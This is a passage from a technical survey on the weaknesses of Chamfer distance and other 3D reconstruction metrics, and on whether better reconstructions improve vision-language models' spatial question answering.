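In mathematics, a distance has to satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. Fan and colleagues point out that Chamfer distance doesn't satisfy it. For example, one scene has a chair on the left, another has the chair 1 metre further to the right, and a third has a chair in both places, with each chair reduced to a single point. With the averaged formula, the left and right scenes are 1 + 1 = 2 apart. Each of them is only 0.5 from the two-chair scene, because its single point has an exact match there, and so does one of the two points in the two-chair scene. The detour through the third scene is therefore 1, half the direct distance.

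This has a practical consequence, because it rewards hedging. Suppose a model recognizes the table in the earlier scene but can't tell whether the chair is 1 metre to its left or 1 metre to its right. These are the unsquared scores for three strategies, ignoring small gaps between points:

| Reconstruction | Chair really on the left | Chair really on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chair | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
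| Chair on the left | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Half of the chair's points on each side | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The scene with two thin chairs is wrong in both cases but has the best average Chamfer distance. Fan and colleagues found similar behaviour with a simple flat shape that had a disc beside it half the time. The point cloud with the lowest expected Chamfer distance had some of its points where the disc might be.

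### Many points, one neighbour

Halving the number of points on a chair barely changes Chamfer distance, because several reference points can share the same nearest predicted point. A reconstruction might put 20 points on the chair instead of 200, leaving the chair's reference points an average of 10 cm from the nearest predicted point. If those are a tenth of all reference points, the score rises by only about 1 cm, even though the chair may no longer be recognizable.

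Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Density-aware Chamfer Distance as a Comprehensive Metric for Point Cloud Completion*, tested how Chamfer distance responds to uneven coverage. They combined a complete but noisy version of each shape with a clean version that lacked a part, and reduced the result to 2,048 points. By varying how many points came from the noisy version, they controlled how unevenly the points covered the shape. As coverage became less even, Chamfer distance hardly changed when there was little noise and improved when there was a lot. A model can therefore improve its score by crowding points into the visible part of an object and placing few in the hidden part, where they are more likely to be wrong.

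The same paper shows the opposite case, where a more even cloud scores slightly worse. When the model PCN generated twice as many points and then thinned them to the usual number, its Chamfer distance rose from 9.78 to 10.29 (in units of 0.0001), but its earth mover's distance, which pairs the points one to one, fell from 6.80 to 4.27.

These experiments used models from 2021 or earlier, but the weakness is in the formula, so it still affects new work. In *LiFlow*, matching each point to its nearest target during training let several points move to the same place, which left the completed scenes too thin. *LiFlow* added a two-way Chamfer distance to the training to spread the points out. This term penalizes areas with no points nearby, but it doesn't stop points from sharing a neighbour.

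### Outliers

If one of reconstruction B's 2,000 points ends up 10 metres from the scene, the unsquared score rises by 0.005, or about 4%. The squared score rises by 0.05, which is seven times the error of all the other points combined.

This explains why papers make opposite complaints. Wu and colleagues say that outliers have too much influence and blame the squaring, although the formula they print is unsquared. *Field imaging framework for morphological characterization of aggregates with computer vision* uses the unsquared version and warns that a small share of points with large errors may hardly affect it. Fan and colleagues chose Chamfer distance partly because it tolerates outliers better than Hausdorff distance, which depends on the single largest error. Both versions tolerate outliers better than Hausdorff distance does, but the squared one is still very sensitive to them.

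Turkar and colleagues compare maps of a real building that three systems made from a robot's laser scans. The FAST-LIO2 map is visibly more detailed than the LeGO-LOAM map, but its Chamfer distance is 13 times as high (47.9 million against 3.7 million). They attribute this to the very different densities of the two maps. Outliers could explain it just as well, because the largest error for FAST-LIO2 is 221 metres. About 1,000 points that far off would account for its whole score, and maps like these can have tens of millions of points. On the other three datasets, FAST-LIO2 has the lowest Chamfer distance of the three systems.

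Shapes with large errors dominate an average over a test set in the same way. In Wu and colleagues' results, the worst quarter of the shapes contributes half of the total Chamfer distance, and the worst half contributes 80%. A model can therefore improve its average a lot by doing better on its few worst shapes. *Align-VAE* (2026) reports medians for most of its tests, which avoids this problem. But a model that fails completely on 40% of the shapes can have almost the same median as one that never fails.

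### The number of points

Even a perfect reconstruction rarely scores 0, because evaluators usually sample points at random from the two surfaces, and the points don't coincide even if the surfaces do. Bruns and Jensfelt (2022), in *On the Evaluation of RGB-D-based Categorical Pose and Shape Estimation*, show the effect of sampling with a 10 cm mug that has no handle and two reconstructions that wrongly add different handles. Most of the measured error comes from gaps between the sampled points rather than from the handles, so how much worse one reconstruction scores than the other depends heavily on the number of points.

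We can estimate the size of this effect. If N random points cover a surface of area S, the average distance from a place on the surface to the nearest point is about half of √(S/N). For a table and chair with a total surface of 4 square metres, a perfect reconstruction would get these scores with the averaged, unsquared formula:

| Points in each cloud | Score of a perfect reconstruction |
|---|---|
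| 1,024 | 6.3 cm |
| 5,000 | 2.8 cm |
| 100,000 | 0.6 cm |
| 200,000 | 0.4 cm |

All four point counts appear in published work. Fan and colleagues used 1,024 for most objects, *3D Shape Recovery of Human-Made Space Objects from Light Curves* (2026) uses 5,000, and *WorldRecon* uses 200,000. With 1,024 points, a perfect reconstruction of the table and chair scores more than half of reconstruction B's 12 cm. The point count matters even more in summed versions, because each extra point can add to the total.

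Bruns and Jensfelt found that most papers don't state how many reference points they used, and they advise against using Chamfer distance for evaluation. They prefer the F-score, which is based on the share of points within a fixed distance. Most researchers still report Chamfer distance but add other scores. *WorldRecon* reports it with an F-score and a measure of surface direction, and the study of space objects reports it with Hausdorff distance and IoU. That study also states the number of points and that the distances are unsquared, which readers need to know to compare results.

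*Align-VAE* removes most of the sampling problem by measuring the distance from each sampled point to the other surface, instead of to the nearest sampled point on it. A perfect reconstruction then scores 0 with any number of points. This only works if both shapes have a continuous surface, such as a triangle mesh.

### Close together but not connected

The penalty for leaving out an object depends on how close it is to other objects. In the earlier example, the penalty for the missing chair is 0.10 because the chair is 1 metre from the table. If the chair were pushed under the table, so that its points were on average only 20 cm from the table's, the penalty would be 0.02. *GeoCD* (Alonso, Li and Li, 2025) lists outliers, shared neighbours and the reliance on straight-line distances among the measure's known limits, and proposes a version that approximates distances along the surface.

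A small gap also hardly changes the score, even when a chair leg stops 1 cm below the seat and no longer supports anything. *Decompose, Verify, Evolve* (Ma, Yu et al., 2026) tested this on 585 objects that several methods had rebuilt from simple solid parts. An object passed if its parts were connected and it could stand, hang or rest against a wall as the real object would. Chamfer distances are in hundredths of roughly the object's size.

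| Method | Chamfer distance | Objects that passed |
|---|---|---|
| EMS | 2.62 | 60.5% |
| SQ | 2.21 | 72.6% |
| Marching-Primitives | 1.83 | 77.3% |
| SuperDec | 1.76 | 56.2% |
| SuperFlex | 1.54 | 81.7% |
| PhysDec, original prompts | 1.53 | 88.4% |
| PhysDec-Evolved | 1.53 | 99.0% |

SuperDec has a better Chamfer distance than SQ, but its pass rate on the stability test is 16 points lower. Ma and colleagues report that most of the older methods' failures were shapes that fitted well but had disconnected parts. The other older methods rank in the same order on both measures, so Chamfer distance is still some guide to stability. The last two rows show two versions of the researchers' own system with practically equal Chamfer distances, but one fails the test almost 12 times as often as the other. For a spatial question such as whether a seat rests on its legs, that difference matters more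 than a slightly better fit.

### Right shape, wrong place

The same displacement can produce very different Chamfer distances depending on its direction. If a model places a tabletop 6 cm too high, every point is 6 cm off and the score is 12 cm. If it slides a tabletop that is 1 metre wide 6 cm to the side, 94% of the points still lie on the correct surface. The other 6% are off by 3 cm on average, so the score is only 0.36 cm. An error in a table's distance from the wall can therefore have almost no effect on the score.

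Some evaluations remove position from the score. Bruns and Jensfelt note that earlier studies of pose and shape compared each object with its reference in the object's own coordinates, as if the model had placed it perfectly. A chair on the wrong side of the table then scores as well as one on the correct side. Bruns and Jensfelt recommend comparing the shapes where the model placed them.

Unlike IoU, Chamfer distance can detect that a chair faces the wrong way, because the backrest moves, but the effect on a whole scene's score is small. Suppose the chair has 10% of the scene's points, the backrest has 30% of the chair's points, and turning the chair leaves the backrest points an average of 25 cm from their nearest neighbours in the other point cloud. The score is 1.5 cm, an eighth of reconstruction B's, even though "in front of the chair" now means the opposite side.

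Chamfer distance also does not depend on which object each point belongs to. Suppose a room has two identically shaped chairs, a red one to the left of the table and a blue one to the right. If a reconstruction swaps them, its points are in the same positions as the original points, so the Chamfer distance is 0 even though the red chair is no longer on the left. Squaring or averaging the distances, or adding more points, makes no difference because every distance is zero. The four scores that Turkar and colleagues propose as an alternative do not detect the swap either, because they use only the points' coordinates.

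An evaluator can catch the swap by comparing the clouds one object at a time, red chair with red chair and blue with blue. If the chairs are 2 metres apart, each would then score over 3 metres. *RobOralScan*, which trains a robot to scan teeth, does something similar with another score. It divides the reference into teeth and gums and reports how much of each the scan covers. Comparing the chairs, however, requires labels on the prediction as well as the reference, and a model that returns only coordinates doesn't provide them.

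## Earth mover's distance, F-score and other geometry scores

Chamfer distance matches each point to its nearest neighbour in the other shape and averages the distances. Other scores pair the points one to one, use only the largest distance, or count the points that lie within a set distance. The best-ranked reconstruction can change depending on which score is used.

The scores below are for the earlier example of a table and chair. Reconstruction A has a perfect table but no chair, and B has both, with every point 6 cm off. Each has 2,000 points, so A has 200 extra points on its table. Lower scores are better, except for the F-score.

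| Score | A (no chair) | B (6 cm off) | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth mover's distance | 0.10 m or more | 0.06 m | B |
| Density-aware Chamfer distance | about 0.1 | 1.0 | A |
| Hausdorff distance | 1 m | 0.06 m | B |
| F-score at 5 cm | 0.95 | 0 | A |
| F-score at 10 cm | 0.95 | 1.0 | B |

### Earth mover's distance

Earth mover's distance (EMD) gives every predicted point its own partner in the reference and picks the pairing with the smallest total distance. With φ(p) for the partner of p and N for the number of points in each cloud,

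EMD(P, Q) = min over all pairings φ of (1/N) × Σ ‖p − φ(p)‖

Some papers report the sum without dividing by N. In A, the 200 spare points have to move at least 1 m each to form the chair, so the average distance is at least 0.10 m.

Because points can't share a partner, EMD penalizes a chair that has 20 points instead of 200. The other 180 must be matched to points on the table, which adds at least 9 cm to the EMD, while Chamfer distance rises by only about 1 cm. EMD also detects sideways shifts. Sliding a 1-metre tabletop 6 cm to the side gives a Chamfer distance of 0.36 cm but an EMD of 6 cm. If a model shifts a whole shape without changing it, EMD equals the length of the shift.

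Under EMD, hedging also no longer improves the average score. Suppose the chair could be in either of two places, 3 metres apart with the table between them. Leaving the chair out, putting it in one of the two places and putting half of its points in each all have an average EMD of 0.15 m. With Chamfer distance, splitting the points had the best average.

EMD is slow to compute and sensitive to sampling. It requires equal numbers of points in the two clouds, and Turkar and colleagues put its computing time at about n² log n. Going from 2,000 points to 200,000 would therefore take about 16,000 times as long, so programs often use approximations. EMD also depends on point density as well as shape. If a perfect reconstruction has 20% of its points on the chair and the reference has 10%, the surplus adds at least 0.10 m to the EMD, as much as a missing chair would. Wu and colleagues add that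 EMD can give better scores to a smooth, compact shape that has lost its details.

EMD is still common. Caytuiro and Sipiran's table of 28 shape generators lists EMD alongside Chamfer distance for more than half of them, and an F-score for only a few.

### Density-aware Chamfer distance

Wu and colleagues wanted a score that is as cheap as Chamfer distance but penalizes crowding. Density-aware Chamfer distance (DCD) keeps the nearest neighbours and divides the credit for a match by the number of points that share it:

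DCD(P, Q) = ½ × [ (1/|P|) × Σ (1 − e^(−α‖p − q‖) / n_q) + (1/|Q|) × Σ (1 − e^(−α‖q − p‖) / n_p) ]

In the first sum, q is the nearest reference point to p, and n_q is the number of predicted points whose nearest reference point is q. The second sum does the same in the other direction. The score runs from 0 to 1, so a single outlier can't dominate it.

If a reconstruction has only 20 points on the chair, each one is the nearest neighbor of about ten reference points, and each of those reference points gets at most a tenth of the full credit. The DCD is then at least 0.09, nearly as bad as the 0.1 for leaving the chair out.

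The result depends heavily on α, which sets how quickly credit falls with distance. Wu and colleagues use 1,000 to evaluate single objects. In a room measured in metres, a point would then lose half its credit at 0.7 mm, and B would score 1, the worst possible, for being 6 cm off. (Their gradient analysis uses squared distances, which would give B 0.97.) Even a perfect reconstruction would score close to 1 if the evaluator sampled 2,000 random points from each surface, because neighbouring points would be about 2 cm apart. For rooms, α has to suit the unit of measurement and the point spacing.

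### Hausdorff distance and geodesic Chamfer distance

Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between any point and its nearest neighbour in the other cloud:

HD(P, Q) = max( max over p of min ‖p − q‖, max over q of min ‖q − p‖ )

Hausdorff distance is useful when a single large error matters, such as a missing obstacle in a robot's map. A scores 1 metre no matter how small the missing chair is. But one stray point 10 metres from the scene raises B's score from 0.06 to 10 metres. Turkar and colleagues' paper gives the correct formula, but its verbal definition uses the farthest point in the other cloud instead of the nearest, which would give even identical clouds a positive score.

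Geodesic distance is measured along the surface instead of in a straight line. The top of a table and a chair seat beneath it may be 20 cm apart in a straight line, with no short path along a surface between them. Alonso and colleagues' GeoCD approximates geodesic distance by merging the predicted and reference point clouds, linking every point to its five nearest neighbours and measuring paths of up to two links. Because these paths can pass through reference points, they can bridge a gap in the prediction, such as a leg that stops short of the seat.

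GeoCD is a training tool more than an evaluation score. Alonso and colleagues trained models with ordinary Chamfer distance, then for one more pass through the data with GeoCD. For a small model, Chamfer distance fell by 3% and the F-score rose from 26.5% to 28.2%. The GeoCD pass took about six hours, while 100 passes with Chamfer distance had taken five minutes.

The printed formula would also make a poor evaluation score. To keep training smooth, it replaces the distance to the nearest point with −log Σ e^(−d), summed over all points in the other cloud, and sets d to 1 for points without a short path. With 2,048 points, those points dominate the sum, so a perfectly placed point and one with nothing near it both get about −6.6.

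### F-score at a distance threshold

The F-score for shapes is F1 applied to surface points. Precision is the share of predicted points within a distance d of the reference, and recall is the share of reference points within d of the prediction.

A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.9 at both thresholds, so its F-score is 0.95. All of B's points fail at 5 cm and pass at 10 cm.

*What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?* (Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues, 2019) argued for the F-score over IoU and Chamfer distance. It compared a chair with two others that matched its lower half but had completely wrong upper halves. Both had an F-score of 0.56, but their Chamfer distances differed a lot because the wrong parts lay at different distances from the original. The F-score ignores how far off a wrong point is. This helps with stray points but is a drawback when the question is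 how far the chair is from the table.

They recommend a threshold of at most 1% of the side of the reconstructed volume. In a room 5 metres wide, that is 5 cm, where A scores higher than B, but B scores higher at 2%, or 10 cm. The ranking of real models also depends on the threshold. AtlasNet, which builds shapes from surface patches, outperformed a baseline that looks up the training shape closest to the true one at thresholds above 2%. At 1%, AtlasNet had the smallest share of highly accurate reconstructions. Tatarchenko and colleagues found that it rarely leaves parts out but often misplaces them slightly, much like B.

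"F-score at 1%" is also ambiguous. Alonso and colleagues take 1% of the bounding box's diagonal instead of its side, which makes the tolerance 73% larger for a cube.

The F-score still rewards hedging. In the example with two possible chair positions, predicting half a chair on each side scores 0.97 at a 10 cm threshold, while leaving the chair out or guessing one side averages 0.95.

### Fitting the prediction to the reference

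Before scoring, evaluators often move, rotate and rescale the prediction to fit the reference. This is reasonable when the input doesn't determine the scale or coordinate system, but it removes errors that matter for spatial questions. If a reconstructed room is 20% too small in every direction, rescaling removes the error. But a true distance of 2 metres would measure 1.6 metres in the original reconstruction, and that answer would have a mean relative accuracy of 0.6. If the fitting also allowed mirror images, a room with left and right reversed would get a perfect score.

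Fitting can also change the ranking. If B's only error is a 6 cm shift of the whole scene, fitting removes it, and B then beats A on every score in the first table.

In *Structured 3D Scene Representations Improve VLM Spatial Reasoning*, Kocour, Chen and colleagues (2026) use two scores that treat scale differently. They turn a video into a list of objects with 3D boxes and give the list to a vision-language model. To score the boxes, they fit rotation, horizontal position and a scale factor between 0.5 and 2. The model receives the list at its original scale, so a scale error can make its answers less accurate without lowering the detection score. The median scale error in their own reconstructions is below 6%.

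Some tests are designed so that methods don't have to predict orientation. Tatarchenko and colleagues note that most methods of the time predicted shapes in a coordinate system where all chairs face the same way. In that setting, a baseline that only retrieves a similar shape from the training set had the highest mean IoU and led in 30 of 55 categories. When the shapes had to match the camera's view, the baseline no longer clearly outperformed the other methods.

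An evaluation also needs a rule for failed outputs. When a method produces no list for a scene, Kocour and colleagues let the vision-language model answer from the video alone, which pulls that method's gain towards zero. They report the same result when they count only the scenes each method covers. *3D Primitives are a Spatial Language for VLMs* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026; not the survey team) asks models to write code that rebuilds a picture. The share of valid programs is one of five equally weighted parts of the score. If the other four are computed only on valid programs, a model that fails on half the scenes and is perfect on the rest scores 0.9.

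### Do better reconstructions lead to better answers?

None of the four relevant studies from 2026 relates Chamfer distance or a surface F-score to spatial answers. They work with boxes, object positions, camera poses or reconstruction training.

The most direct evidence comes from Kocour and colleagues. On 800 VSI-Bench questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 68.6% from video and 94.8% when it also received a list of the true boxes. (The benchmark's answers come from the same annotations, so this is an upper limit.) They then put one error at a time into the true lists and compared the loss in the model's answers with the loss in F1 for detected boxes, using 592 of the questions, or 572 for unrelated objects. All figures are in points:

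| Change to the list | Loss in answers | Loss in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Object in the question doubled in size | 23.9 | 13.5 |
| Object in the question missing | 17.7 | 9.1 |
| Object in the question moved 1 m | 14.5 | 12.6 |
| Object in the question moved 0.5 m | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Object in the question listed twice | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Unrelated objects added | 1.7 | 20.2 |

When the error is in the object that the question asks about, F1 tracks answer accuracy fairly well. The main exception is a missing object, which F1 penalizes less than a misplaced one because a misplaced box counts as both a miss and a false positive. F1 and answer accuracy differ most in the last row, where the researchers added objects that don't exist. The size of that F1 loss depends on how many objects they added, and the added objects belong to categories that no question mentions. They would harm the answers more if a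 question asked about them.

These results suggest that B would be more useful than A for answering questions. A missing object hurt performance more than twice as much as a shift of half a metre, which is eight times B's error. But DCD and the F-score at 5 cm both rank A higher.

Lists from real systems show a similar mismatch. The list from ConceptGraphs, an earlier mapping system, has an F1 of 0.33, and Kocour and colleagues' own list has 0.32. But the ConceptGraphs list adds only 0.9 points to the model's accuracy, while theirs adds 5.9. They point out that their list contains the objects in the questions far more often. Scale errors, which the F1 scores ignore, may also contribute to the gap.

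Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GeoReader*, compared true camera poses with poses estimated from the images. They trained and tested six models with each source on MindCube-Tiny, a set of 1,050 multiple-choice questions about scenes shown from a few viewpoints:

| Model | True poses | Estimated poses | Change with estimated poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.0 | 86.5 | +9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.6 | 93.2 | +7.6 |
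| Qwen3-VL-4B | 92.3 | 94.3 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.5 | 93.4 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.4 | 82.2 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 89.2 | 81.1 | −8.1 |

More accurate geometry did not reliably improve the answers. Part of the variation probably comes from the training runs, since the 7B model did worse with true poses than the 3B model. But large errors clearly matter. When Li and colleagues assigned the poses to the wrong images without retraining, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 63.1%, which is lower than the 77.2% it scored with the pose information removed.

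A model can also contain geometric information without using it. Li and colleagues tested a released version of 3DThinker, which is trained to match its internal representations to those of a reconstruction model. Replacing these representations with zeros left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.9% compared with 62.7%. We would therefore learn little about such a model's answers by scoring the geometry inside it.

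Training a model to reconstruct scenes may still help it reason. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) reports that training on worked reasoning steps added 2.6 points on ReVSI, and 6.9 points if the model had first learned reconstruction. The paper compares models with and without reconstruction training, so this result doesn't show whether better reconstructions lead to better reasoning.

Liu, Qian and colleagues report the weakest link between reconstruction and question answering, a correlation of 0.12 across nine models. F1 for reconstructed objects ranged from 0.44 to 0.94, while accuracy on questions about relations stayed between 35.7% and 38.2%. They conclude that skill at reconstruction does not predict question answering, but with only nine models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.59 to 0.73. The accuracies are also too close together to rank the models, because even 800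 questions would leave a margin of error of more than 3 points. F1 may also be a poor measure of position here. It pairs each reconstructed object with a true one, and the definition in the main text sets no maximum distance between them. Without such a limit, a model could get a perfect F1 just by producing the right number of objects.

They also had models write the reconstruction before answering. Gemini-2.5-Pro gained 6.4 points over answering directly, although ordinary step-by-step reasoning helped it slightly more. Claude Opus 4.7, the best at reconstruction, lost 1.1 points, and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B lost 17.6.
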